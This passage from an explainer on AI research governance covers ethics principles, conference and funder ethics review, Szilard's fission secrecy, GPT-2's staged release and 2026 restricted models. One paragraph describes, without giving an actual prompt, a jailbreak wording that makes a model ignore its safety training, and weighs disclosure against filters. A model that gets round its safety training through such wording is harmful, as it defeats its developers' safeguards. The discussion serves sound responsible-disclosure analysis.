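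- Common aims and fiduciary duties. A fiduciary duty is an obligation to act in someone else's best interests, as a doctor must for a patient. AI developers have no equivalent of the patient, and those in private companies owe their main duty to shareholders.
- A professional history with settled norms. Medicine has revised its idea of a good doctor over centuries, often after terrible failures. AI developers come from many disciplines and may never see the people their systems harm.
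- Proven methods of turning principles into practice. Medicine has ethics committees, precedents and professional boards to work out what a principle requires in a particular case. AI developers have to decide for themselves what "fair" means, although people with different political views can reasonably disagree.
- Legal and professional accountability. Doctors can lose their licences, and patients can sue them for malpractice. In most countries, nobody needs a licence to write software.

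Mittelstadt writes that without these supports, companies can sign up to principles without giving anything up and immediately look more trustworthy, and policymakers get a reason not to regulate. He considers the objection that hospitals and drug companies also have to make money, and answers that strict regulation prevents them from sacrificing patients to profit, while AI had no such framework.

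His own history of medicine suggests a better objection. The American Medical Association's first code, in 1847, covered only professional conduct. The Nuremberg Code on medical experiments came a century later, in response to Nazi atrocities. If doctors acquired their supports gradually, the lack of them in AI may only mean that the field is young. A society can also create fiduciary duties by law before a profession develops a shared moral purpose. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026), which proposes designing chatbots as fiduciaries, points out that investment advisers and company officers already have such duties, although finance is not usually considered a calling like medicine.

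How much this helps principles work depends on which support they lack. People may agree on aims more easily for catastrophic risks than for the broad ethics Mittelstadt had in mind, since those who cannot agree on what fairness requires can still agree that nobody should help build a biological weapon. They disagree more about which dangers are likely, as the AAAI panel and Weld's remarks illustrate. Fiduciary duties would help less, because they protect the client, and most victims of a biological weapon would be strangers to the AI company and its customer. A better model is the code of the engineers' society IEEE, whose members must "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public".

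Turning principles into practice is harder for advanced AI than for medicine because part of the difficulty is technical. An ethics committee cannot work out how to keep a self-improving system under strict control if nobody knows how to make a model reliably pursue the intended goals. On accountability, Mittelstadt's claim that the ACM had no formal sanction beyond expulsion does not match the ACM's 2022 procedures, but he is right that its penalties do not stop anyone from working. He suggests licensing developers of high-risk systems, beginning with uses such as police facial recognition.

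Medicine improved its norms after seeing what happened without them. AI researchers might not get the chance to learn from a failure if it were bad enough, so Mittelstadt's worry still applies even if AI research, as a young profession, could develop the missing supports in time.

### A research code and a power of veto

Two proposals from 2026 address the lack of working methods and the lack of enforcement. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a code for the AI safety field on what researchers should accept as adequate evidence. Mainstream AI researchers usually try to show what a system can do and report its average performance, whereas safety researchers have to show that a system will not do certain things, even when someone pushes it to. For them, a success rate of 99.9% is less informative than the 0.1% of cases that failed.

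The code has eight principles, including independent verification and a structured account of uncertainty. Conferences, funders and laboratories could score research against these principles on a three-level scale. The code also has four levels of disclosure, for results that would be dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish in full. Navaie claims only that compliance would let outsiders check what people say about an AI system, not that it would make the system safe. The code is narrower than the ACM code but much easier to apply, because anyone can find out whether a second team has tested a result, while deciding whether a developer has served the public good takes judgement.

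In a pilot, Navaie assessed ten papers on alignment. Nine discussed limitations or remaining risks, and four reported worst-case or adversarial results, but only one met the standard for transparency. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external adversarial test of its central claim. With only ten papers, the statistical margin for the share that cite such a check runs from 0% to about 28%. Navaie argues that even the upper figure means independent verification cannot be common. That is probably right, but Navaie both proposed the code and did all the scoring. The measure is also a little unfair, because a paper usually comes out before anyone else can replicate it. Its authors could, however, have arranged an audit beforehand.

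Navaie also reports an audit of eight papers in which the scores agreed well (a kappa of 0.79, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). So people can apply the code fairly consistently, but we don't yet know whether using it would improve research. The code is a proposal, and Navaie acknowledges that the first to adopt it would be at a disadvantage, because authors who report their failures in detail could look worse than competitors who don't.

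*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* proposes a formal right to veto the transfer or deployment of research, in order to prevent military and other abusive uses of AI. The veto would not cover inquiry or publication, and it would apply only to dangers defined in advance, such as credible military use, surveillance of marginalised groups or breaches of international law. A committee would decide, with a right of appeal and protection against retaliation. People from the communities at risk would have binding votes alongside the technical experts. Universities could create such committees by revising their contracts, and funders could make them a condition of grants.

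The paper includes a simple model of why ethics documents fail without a veto. It divides responsibility equally among *n* people or organisations, and assumes that each of the others will cooperate with probability α. The share of responsibility that anyone can enforce is then α^(*n*−1)/*n*. With six participants and α at 0.95, this is about 13%. The formula correctly reflects that when many people share a decision, there may be nobody who takes responsibility for it. But the model sets the enforceable share at 100% wherever a veto exists, so it assumes that vetoes work and cannot be evidence that they do. The paper's better evidence is an analogy with institutions such as ethics boards in biomedical research, which can stop a study.

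The proposal does not specify how the first institutions to adopt a veto would survive the competition. The paper explains well why a single researcher who refuses military money loses out to colleagues who take it. A university with a veto could lose grants and staff to a university without one in the same way, so the collective-action problem would move from researchers to their employers. Frontier AI has no dominant funder that could impose the same conditions on everyone, as NIH could in biology. A company that uses its own model to speed up its research may also never transfer the model to anyone, so the veto would have to cover internal use, and the company would have to grant it to people willing to overrule its management.

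## Ethics review by AI conferences and research funders

Some AI conferences and research funders now require researchers to consider what harm their projects might do, as a condition of publication or funding. Funders review a project before it starts, when researchers can still change the design easily, whereas conferences review it when it is nearly finished.

### Why conferences have power over researchers

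In machine learning, conferences do much of what journals do in other sciences. The leading ones include NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). According to *Some Ethical Issues in the Review Process of Machine Learning Conferences* (2021), submissions to NeurIPS grew by an average of 34% a year between 2014 and 2020, or nearly sixfold overall, while the acceptance rate stayed roughly the same. By 2025 NeurIPS was considering more than 21,000 papers for its main programme and accepting about a quarter of them, so authors have good reason to do what reviewers ask.

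A conference has more control over a paper's prestige than over its circulation. NeurIPS allows authors to post their papers online before it makes a decision, according to its handbook for authors and reviewers (NeurIPS, 2026). A dangerous method may therefore already be public when a reviewer objects to it. Rejection can then hurt the authors' careers without keeping the method from people who want to misuse it.

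### From a proposal to a checklist

In *It's Time to Do Something*, which first appeared in 2018, Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues (2021) compared computing researchers to doctors who write about a treatment's benefits and ignore its side effects. They proposed that peer reviewers insist that every paper and grant proposal rigorously consider all its reasonable broader impacts, both good and bad. They expected arguments over what was reasonable, so they suggested starting with a lenient test, under which authors should address a relevant harm if it had received significant media coverage. That test works better for harms that have already happened than for new ones.

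Hecht and his co-authors thought conferences should still publish papers that would do more harm than good, but that a researcher who kept choosing harmful projects should find it as hard to get a job or promotion as one who had plagiarised. They wanted reviewers to be stricter with grant proposals, since taxpayers should not have to pay for research that is likely to hurt them. They predicted that some authors would paste in boilerplate about harms, but argued that even this would be better than saying nothing.

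In 2020 NeurIPS began requiring a broader impact statement with every submission. The statement did not count towards the page limit, and Nanayakkara and colleagues note in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) that official guidance on writing one was limited. They read a sample of 300 statements and sorted what authors wrote by topic, such as privacy or jobs, and by how specific and certain it was. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) provides a dataset of all 1,898 statements from that year.

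As expected, the statements included boilerplate. Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025), in *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, summarise the research: authors often skipped the statements or wrote very little, and many focused on benefits while avoiding risks. Theorists struggled to think of any consequences. Some authors may also have deliberately played down risks, because the reviewers who read the statements also help decide whether to accept the paper.

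Markus and colleagues also classified 101,919 AI papers posted online between 2014 and 2024. Only 12% had a main research question about a social or ethical matter, and the share of text devoted to such matters fluctuated without a clear trend. This is weak evidence that impact statements did not change what the field studies. The effect of one conference's rule could easily be too small to notice among 100,000 papers, and the researchers looked only at abstracts, introductions and conclusions, where an impact statement would not normally appear.

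In 2021, NeurIPS issued ethics guidelines, which Bengio, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2021) described in *NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Guidelines* as support for authors and reviewers considering the ethics of research. As *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* explains, the conference also gave authors a checklist and made the impact statement optional and focused on harms. NeurIPS could also reject papers on ethical grounds, and rejected one that year. It accepted several others on condition that their authors address ethical concerns.

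*A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that similar reviews were spreading to other conferences, including ICLR and several on language and computer vision. The chairs of NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, accepted seven papers conditionally in 2021. NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021) reports that for most of these papers, the authors had to clarify matters such as how they had treated human participants.

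### A flagged paper at NeurIPS

An ethics flag is a reviewer's formal note that a submitted paper raises an ethical concern. For example, a reviewer might flag a paper submitted to NeurIPS in 2026 about a dataset of conversations copied from a public forum.

The team would have had to complete the checklist, which covers reproducibility, research ethics and effects on society, but would not have needed a separate section on broader impacts. Answering "no" to a question is typically not a reason for rejection, and NeurIPS tells reviewers to reward authors for being open about limitations and possible harms. This reduces the incentive to hide them.

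A reviewer then notices that the dataset still contains people's names. The NeurIPS Code of Ethics asks authors to minimise identifying information, and either to get explicit consent from the people in a new dataset or explain why they could not. The reviewer flags the paper, and NeurIPS passes it to an ethics reviewer. NeurIPS (2026) asked volunteer ethics reviewers to take up to five papers each, mostly between 6 and 20 July. The ethics reviewer comments on the risks and recommends ways to reduce them, such as removing the names. NeurIPS does not publicly label the paper as flagged.

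The authors can reply to the comments but cannot upload a revised paper yet, so they can only promise to remove the names. The ordinary reviewers and the area chair, who oversees a group of papers, take the ethics comments and the reply into account. Ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper themselves, but in extreme cases the programme chairs can reject it on ethical grounds, however good the science is. When this happened, NeurIPS gave the authors substantial guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit the paper. NeurIPS can also revoke publication later if it finds that the authors violated the code.

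This procedure is fairly humane, but whether a paper enters it depends heavily on who reads the paper. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) describes an experiment in which NeurIPS sent some of its 2021 submissions to two separate committees. One committee flagged 23 of these papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists, so 39 of the 42 flagged papers were flagged by just one committee.

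Organisers can at least check the flags they receive. At FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, the programme chairs first study a flagged paper to confirm that there is a concern, and may then assign extra reviewers, according to FAccT (2026). This should reduce false alarms, but it doesn't catch problems that every reviewer missed. NeurIPS (2023) reports that its reviewers and area chairs flagged 474 papers in 2022 (4.37% of submissions) and 502 in 2023 (3.77%). Because flagging is so inconsistent, it's hard to tell whether the lower rate means authors were behaving better.

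Rejecting a paper also does little to raise awareness in the wider community, according to *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026). The study interviewed people who had run ethics reviews at conferences on computer security and privacy, and one chair saw rejection as a learning experience for the authors. Some conferences have instead accepted controversial papers and attached a public statement to the first page, which lets everyone learn from the case but still gives the authors a publication.

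### What authors change after a flag

Until recently, there was little evidence about what happened to projects after they were flagged in conference ethics review. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte et al., 2026) tracks flagged papers at ICLR, chosen because it publishes all submissions and reviews, whereas NeurIPS and ICML release rejected papers only if the authors agree.

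The researchers collected 47,893 ICLR submissions and 185,194 reviews from 2021 to 2026. Reviewers flagged 2,498 submissions, and the number of flags rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026 (the 2021 records did not include public flags). Of the flagged papers, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. To find where these went next, the researchers searched a database of scholarly works for similar titles, authors and abstracts. They read both papers in each of the 601 best matches and concluded that 446 were resubmissions of the same project.

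They then found the ethical concern in the original review and compared the relevant parts of the two versions:

| Change after the flag | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No observable change related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly rhetorical, such as a new discussion of harms or a weaker claim | 153 | 34% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures, such as consent, access to data or terms of release | 14 | 3% |
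| Mainly methods, such as data, models or evaluations | 5 | 1% |

In 76 cases, or 17%, researchers changed how they did the research. Some added safety evaluations or checks for leaked data. Others obtained consent, sought approval from an ethics board, removed identifying details or restricted access to their data. In the other 83%, they changed only what they wrote about the concern, or changed nothing.

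To learn why, Nishi and colleagues read the full review histories of 25 cases. Authors often answered an ethical criticism at length and made partial concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. Usually only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the concern. In at least one case, that reviewer scored the paper higher than reviewers who had not mentioned ethics, so the authors could reasonably conclude that it had not been rejected over ethics.

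One author, whom the study calls P2, thought some of the concerns were fair but felt that the reviewers had focused on one aspect of the project and missed the larger picture. After ICLR rejected the paper, P2's team removed that aspect, rewrote the introduction for computer scientists and recruited 5,000 participants for another round of data labelling. Despite this work, P2 considered the main criticism a matter of presentation and peer review "an editorial process". Another author rewrote the abstract and introduction, left the methods and results almost unchanged, and compared review to a coin flip, which is a fair description of ethics flags at NeurIPS in 2021.

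The 17% figure does not measure the effect of a flag. Comparing two versions of a paper doesn't show why it changed, and the study has no comparison group of similar papers without flags. Researchers often improve their methods between submissions anyway, so the true effect among these papers could be smaller than 17%. The figure could also understate the effect of the whole system. The search missed any project that authors abandoned because of a flag, which would be the strongest effect of all. It matched only 446 of the 1,857 papers, and nobody knows how many of the others were abandoned, or why. The study also leaves out the 641 flagged papers that ICLR presumably accepted, whose authors may have had to keep their promises.

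Some flagged papers need no change to the research. A reviewer may be mistaken, or the authors may have obtained consent and forgotten to mention it, in which case adding a sentence is the right response. Six of the 25 review histories involved practices that the authors already had in place. Nishi and colleagues picked the 25 for variety, so we can't tell from them how common such cases are, but they do show that the 83% are not all failures.

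The study covers only one conference. Its four coders met to calibrate their judgements but did not report how often they agreed, and only three of the 25 authors they invited agreed to an interview. But the study is much better evidence than anything available on codes of conduct for AI, because it records what hundreds of researchers did rather than what they said they would do. Only very generous assumptions about the missing papers would support the conclusion that flags usually redirect research.

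### Making a flag follow the paper

Nishi and colleagues attribute the pattern largely to reviewers losing their influence over a paper once their conference rejects it. The next conference's reviewers may never notice the problem. Nishi and colleagues therefore propose that authors confidentially tell the next conference about any earlier ethics flag, including the type of concern and whether they changed the research or disputed the criticism. An independent ethics reviewer could then look at the new version, but would not give the ordinary reviewers the earlier review, its scores or the name of the earlier conference. The new conference would not have to agree with the old one.

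NeurIPS tells reviewers not to seek out previous reviews of a resubmitted paper, because doing so could reveal who wrote it. A confidential disclosure would avoid this problem. The complaint that flags are partly a matter of luck is harder to answer. Two teams could do the same thing, and only the one with the more alert reviewer would have to disclose a flag when resubmitting. The fresh assessment is meant to protect that team, but it would still face extra scrutiny and delay.

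The proposal also depends on authors being honest when it is against their interests. ICLR's flags are public, so another conference could check them, but NeurIPS does not reveal its own, so conferences would have to share records. NeurIPS already reserves the right to tell "sister conferences" the identities of people who violate its ethics code.

Nishi and colleagues also suggest requiring authors to pass an ethics review of their research plan before they submit a full paper. Authors would then get criticism early enough for it to affect how they collect data. But they would have to know months in advance where a paper was going, and many would not. Funders are better placed to review plans, because researchers already have to describe them to get a grant.

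### Why human-subjects boards leave a gap

Universities in the United States already have institutional review boards, or IRBs, to protect people who take part in research. Researchers cannot start collecting data from participants until a board approves the plan. The boards apply federal rules based on the principles of the Belmont Report of 1979, a response to abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated.

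Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe two reasons why this system misses most AI research. First, the federal rules apply to research about human subjects, so many boards decline to review research about an algorithm, even when the algorithm could later affect millions of people. Second, when a board does have jurisdiction, under the rules it "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". For example, it can ask whether volunteers consented to help test a surveillance tool, but not how a repressive government might use it.

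One argument for this exclusion is that a board can estimate the risk to participants from a study's plan, but is much less likely to predict how the results will be used. Another is that boards would have great power over which questions people may ask if they could stop research because of its possible effects on society. Still, the exclusion leaves nobody responsible for asking about those effects.

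Funders have tended to ask about the benefits of research. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) observes that the US National Science Foundation, UK Research and Innovation and the European Union's Horizon 2020 programme all asked applicants to describe the impact of their work, but mostly in terms such as public benefit. Applicants competing for money had little reason to volunteer possible harms.

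### How Stanford holds back grant money

Stanford University set up its Ethics and Society Review in 2020 to fill this gap for AI research. The university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) does not release a grant until the researchers have completed the review. This gives the review the same kind of leverage that NIH had over biologists, on a much smaller scale.

Applicants submit a statement of at least a page with their proposal. They describe risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They must also state principles that anyone in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and explain how their own design applies them. Bernstein and colleagues added this second part because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

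HAI first judges the proposals on their merits and sends the panel those it wants to fund. At least two academics read each proposal, one from the project's broad field and one with a different perspective. They comment on it and score their concern from 1 to 5, and the panel meets to discuss the most worrying cases. The panel either recommends a project for funding or asks the researchers to respond, several times if necessary. It can recommend against funding as a last resort, but HAI makes the final decision.

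In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small "seed" grants. It asked the researchers on all six large projects and ten of the seed projects for a response. For 26 of the 35 seed projects, panellists raised a risk that the researchers had not mentioned. The panel eventually supported all 41 proposals.

One seed project aimed to sense people's stress at work noninvasively. The researchers acknowledged that employers or governments could use the technology for surveillance, but said only that they would take privacy seriously. When the panel asked for specifics, they explained how they would protect the project's data, but not what would happen once the technology left the laboratory. After further discussion, they promised to describe the privacy protections and their importance in every paper from the project, and the panel was satisfied. Such descriptions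 may help to establish a norm, but they would not restrain an employer who wanted to monitor staff.

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers of the 35 seed projects, and 23 replied. All were willing to go through the process again, and 58% said it had influenced the design of their project. One engineer described the team's motive as professional pride: "We don't want to be embarrassed by not having thought about obvious downstream harms". The team spent two hours thinking up bad uses for its technology. This suggests that a compulsory review can work partly because researchers would be ashamed to fall short of a professional norm.

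The 58% is much higher than the 17% of resubmitted papers in which Nishi and colleagues saw real changes, but the two numbers measure different things. The Stanford researchers were reporting on themselves to the people who ran the programme, and those who replied may have liked it more than those who didn't. A few had applied for the grants because of the ethics review, and nobody recorded the researchers' views beforehand. In follow-up interviews, conducted by people outside the programme, only four of 16 researchers could point to specific changes in their projects. Two of the four described significant changes, including one whose team was considering making privacy its main research question. Six others expected the review to shape projects that were still at an early stage. Four out of 16 is a better comparison with the 17%, though the sample is tiny. It gives no strong reason to think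 that early review changes several times as many projects as conference review, even if the argument for reviewing early is sound.

Researchers also disagreed about how much power the panel should have. Eleven interviewees supported allowing it to reject an especially problematic proposal, but some engineers worried that fear of harm would stop people from examining important questions. Bernstein and colleagues reply that the review does not threaten academic freedom, because researchers can look for money elsewhere. That is a good defence of the review's fairness, but it also makes the review a weaker safeguard than NIH's control of funding, since a biologist had few other places to go when NIH withheld money.

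The Stanford programme has since grown, and by November 2024 it had reviewed over 160 proposals, involving more than 250 researchers and $67 million (Stanford HAI, 2024). Stanford (2023) reported that other parts of the university were exploring the process and that several major technology companies were using it as a model. It did not name the companies, so outsiders cannot check whether any of their reviews could block or delay a project.

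The European Union's Horizon 2020 program did something similar on a much larger scale, reviewing the ethics of every proposal it was considering for funding. According to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*, applicants completed a checklist, and at least two outside experts examined each proposal that went on to a full screening. Stanford HAI has urged the National Science Foundation to ask applicants to describe the possible harms of their research as well as its benefits. This would bring far more American research under review than one university could.

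### How much of the danger these reviews reach

These reviewers mostly discuss more immediate problems than the catastrophic risks of advanced AI. Stanford HAI reports that bias came up in 80% of its projects, the worsening of inequality in 60%, and privacy in 45%. None of the 14 headings used to sort concerns in the 2021 pilot was about people losing control of an AI system. This is partly because the researchers were proposing things like tutoring systems and medical tools, which were unlikely to escape human control.

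Misuse gets much more attention. It came up in 61% of Stanford's projects, and one of these shows how it can help to review a project before the algorithm is built, rather than afterwards, as conferences do. A team wanted to build an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. Examples in the instructions for their statement helped them realise that someone could use the tool to design poisons. They promised to publicise its intended uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel thought this was not enough for a tool so attractive to malicious users. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and came back voluntarily for more advice. The panel then developed a framework for dealing with the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

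The NeurIPS code also covers misuse. NeurIPS asks authors to consider whether people could use their technology to injure or kill, and to put safeguards on the release of high-risk models. It refuses research whose main purpose is to make weapons more lethal. The code's safety clause mentions harmful "side effects", which a reviewer might interpret broadly enough to include an AI agent acting against its developers' wishes. But the code does not mention loss of control or automated AI research, and a reviewer with two weeks to read five papers is unlikely to raise a risk that it leaves out.

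Adding these risks to the code would be easy, but much of the work that creates them never reaches a conference or an outside funder. Frontier developers train their models with their own money and can use them internally without publishing anything. Their employees do submit papers, and both chairs of the 2026 NeurIPS ethics review work for technology companies. But a company decides what to submit, and if a conference demanded too much, it could publish on its own website instead. Hecht and colleagues saw this gap in 2018 and hoped that technology journalists would fill it by asking companies about the downsides of their products, but journalists can ask only about research they know exists.

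University research still matters for misuse, since anyone can use a published method, and today's students may later work for frontier developers. To reach the developers directly, a review would have to control access to something they need. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could make new staff positions depend on a similar process. Making computing time depend on review would work even better at a frontier developer, because no large training run or experiment can happen without it. But the company would be both the funder and the applicant, and could waive the requirement whenever a rival got ahead.

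## Withholding or delaying the release of AI research

Scientists normally publish their findings so that colleagues can check, correct and build on them. They also get credit by publishing first. A researcher who withholds a dangerous result gives up these benefits, and gains nothing if someone else publishes it a month later. Nuclear physicists faced this problem in 1939, and their first attempt to solve it failed.

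### The physicists' secret

In January 1939 news reached New York that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. Leo Szilard, an unemployed Hungarian refugee, had worried for five years that a nuclear chain reaction could lead to a bomb. He asked physicists at Columbia University to keep their work on fission secret. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist there, answered "Nuts!" Weart explains in *Scientists with a secret* that both men thought they were being conservative, Fermi by playing down an unlikely possibility and Szilard by assuming the worst and taking precautions.

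On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a team in Paris. He warned that if fission released neutrons, which could split more atoms, physicists might have to stop publishing on the subject, and he promised to cable if they agreed to stop. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later but did not mention secrecy. No cable came, so in March the French published their finding that fission does release neutrons.

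In a telegram of 31 March, Szilard's friends proposed that physicists send papers to journals as usual, to establish who was first, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Prominent British physicists promised their support, Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts, and a group in Washington agreed to hold back its results.

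Joliot refused. He believed in open science and thought a bomb was many years away. As far as he knew, only two refugees on the fringes of Columbia were behind the plan, and he did not expect everyone to comply. If rivals published first, his team might struggle to raise money for research on nuclear power, and a press report had wrongly suggested that Americans had already published the French result. On 22 April his team published an estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). The estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible and prompted official research programmes in Britain and Germany.

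In February 1940, Szilard (1940) asked the editor of *Physical Review* not to print his paper on nuclear reactors until he gave permission. He also suggested paying young physicists extra if they held back results, because they had not yet established their reputations.

In June 1940, as the German army overran France, Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, started the scheme that finally worked. He wrote to journal editors, who agreed to let his committee see papers on fission before printing them. The committee let harmless papers through and circulated sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. It expected to publish the sensitive papers later with their original dates, so the authors would keep their credit. Within weeks, Breit had imposed complete censorship on American fission research without government involvement. The National Academy of Sciences and the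 National Research Council later announced "voluntary censorship" of all US scientific publications, and TIME reported that *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one.

Fermi and a student measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons and found that it absorbs very few, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep this secret, but he did so after a senior colleague at Columbia asked too. German researchers later got the measurement wrong, gave up on carbon, and turned to a much rarer material, which they never obtained enough of. Weart thinks that publication could conceivably have changed the course of the war. That is speculative, but the German mistake is unusually good evidence that secrecy can deprive an adversary of something useful. The secrecy also had a downside, because the British regarded carbon as an unlikely choice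 too.

Breit had advantages that AI researchers lack. Nearly all important American physics papers went through one journal, and by 1940 his colleagues feared the same enemy. AI researchers can post a paper or a model online without asking an editor, and many of them work for competing companies.

### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI explained that it was withholding the full model, the training code and the data because people might use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language on a large scale, for example for fake news, impersonation and spam. It published a much smaller version and called its decision an experiment. It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the full model,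 but wanted to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the implications.

In May OpenAI adopted a staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time while selected research institutions studied the largest. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found the text from three of the versions. The sizes are in parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts during training:

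| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | – |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% | 6.91 |

According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, people in AI policy mostly welcomed OpenAI's caution, while many machine learning researchers criticised it. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported complaints from academics that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI only wanted publicity. EFF, a digital rights group, objected to hinting at dangers without providing evidence. VentureBeat pointed out that outsiders could not fully verify the results. By contrast, The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that AI research could make sustainable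 progress only if researchers considered how people might misuse released models.

The complaint about verification is the strongest because it applies whether or not GPT-2 was dangerous. If the model was nothing special, withholding it did little harm or good.

Other teams replicated GPT-2 within months, and by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five of them. Some teams also held back models. Hugging Face decided not to release the largest version, and a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI initially withheld the large versions of its own model, Grover. Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, announced that he would publish his replica in defiance of OpenAI, but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and other researchers.

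Two master's students at Brown University published their replica of GPT-2 before OpenAI released the original. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, estimated that training the replica took about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. Neither student had worked on language models before. They argued that if they could do it, so could an overwhelming number of other people, and that defenders needed such models to detect machine-written text.

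When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse. Its partners had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, and its detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, a rate OpenAI considered too low to rely on. The delay may have prevented misuse, but more likely GPT-2 was not useful enough to attract much. The half-size version had been public since August, and people found its text almost as convincing.

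Withholding a model also gets harder as computing gets cheaper. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's calculation that training a model to GPT-2's level cost about $43,000 in 2019. Seven years later, he could beat its score on a set of 22 tests for about $73. A developer may also lose control of a model much sooner through a leak. In 2022, Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service before publishing the weights (the trained parameters), but according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), someone leaked them after 12 days.

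### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

OpenAI borrowed the term "responsible disclosure" from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw usually tell the software's maker first and the public later. OpenAI's critics also cited computer security when they argued for publishing everything promptly. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warn both sides against assuming that what works for software works for AI.

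Researchers deciding whether to publish can weigh how much a publication would help attackers against how much it would help defenders. Attackers gain most if they can use a result but would not have discovered it themselves, and little otherwise. The form of publication also matters. A paper is enough for an expert, while trained model weights help someone who cannot afford to train a model. Defenders gain if they learn something new, an effective defence exists, and people can adopt it cheaply.

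Suppose a researcher finds a security flaw in a web browser. Attackers might well find it too. The browser's maker can probably write a patch within weeks and install it automatically on users' computers, and the patch removes the flaw completely. Telling the maker first and publishing later therefore helps defenders more than attackers.

Suppose a researcher finds a way of wording requests that makes a language model ignore its safety training. Almost anyone could use it immediately. If the model runs only on a company's servers, the company can add a filter for all users at once, so it makes sense to warn the company before publishing, though the filter may not catch a slightly different wording. If thousands of people have already downloaded the model, nobody can make them install a fix, and publishing the details would help attackers for as long as those copies remain in use. A private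 warning could still help the developer when it trains its next model.

Shevlane and Dafoe think misuse of AI is often hard to defend against because it exploits ordinary social habits. They cite criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. The fraud exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is too useful to give up. Software that detected fake voices might have to monitor private calls, and would sometimes flag real voices as fake. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases. Their analysis covers only deliberate misuse, so the other benefits of publication might still outweigh the harm.

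They also reject a common excuse for publishing, that another group will soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask what they would like the whole field to do. This is a sensible way to design a norm, because otherwise everyone could publish on the grounds that everyone else would. It helps less when a researcher's rivals ignore the norm. Joliot did not believe others would keep the findings secret, and if he had done so himself, he would have given up credit and perhaps funding.

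### The Partnership on AI's recommendations

The Partnership on AI, which brings together companies, academics and other groups, began working with OpenAI on publication norms in 2019. The Partnership's white paper *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) made six recommendations. Researchers should report more about their work, including its possible consequences and the computing power it used, and should routinely discuss those consequences. Research leaders should review possible consequences earlier in a project and commend people who identify harms. Conferences and journals should assess how seriously authors have considered consequences, and should set up a separate review for risky papers. That review could lead to removing some details, releasing the work in stages or giving the code only to vetted people. The white paper acknowledges that describing possible misuse could give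 malicious readers ideas.

Conferences have followed the Partnership's recommendations the most, through ethics reviews at NeurIPS and elsewhere. The Partnership deserves only limited credit for this, because NeurIPS had introduced impact statements the year before the recommendations came out. The study of flagged ICLR papers also suggests that these reviews seldom lead authors to change their research. Frontier developers became less open about computing power. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI did not disclose how much computing power it had used, citing both competition and safety.

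The Partnership also asked AI researchers to consider an advisory body like the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises on biological research that people could misuse. That board's influence is uncertain. It once recommended removing parts of a study but reversed its decision after the researchers revised the manuscript, so nobody knows whether they would have complied with the original recommendation. In June 2026 Herzog and colleagues were still calling for a standing forum where AI developers and outside security experts would jointly decide which capabilities needed limits.

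### Restricted models in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted public access to Claude Mythos Preview, its most advanced model at the time, because it could find and exploit unknown software flaws. In September, OpenAI also restricted GPT-6 Astra, which it had rated "Critical" for cybersecurity under its safety policy. Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the model's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI plans to widen access later.

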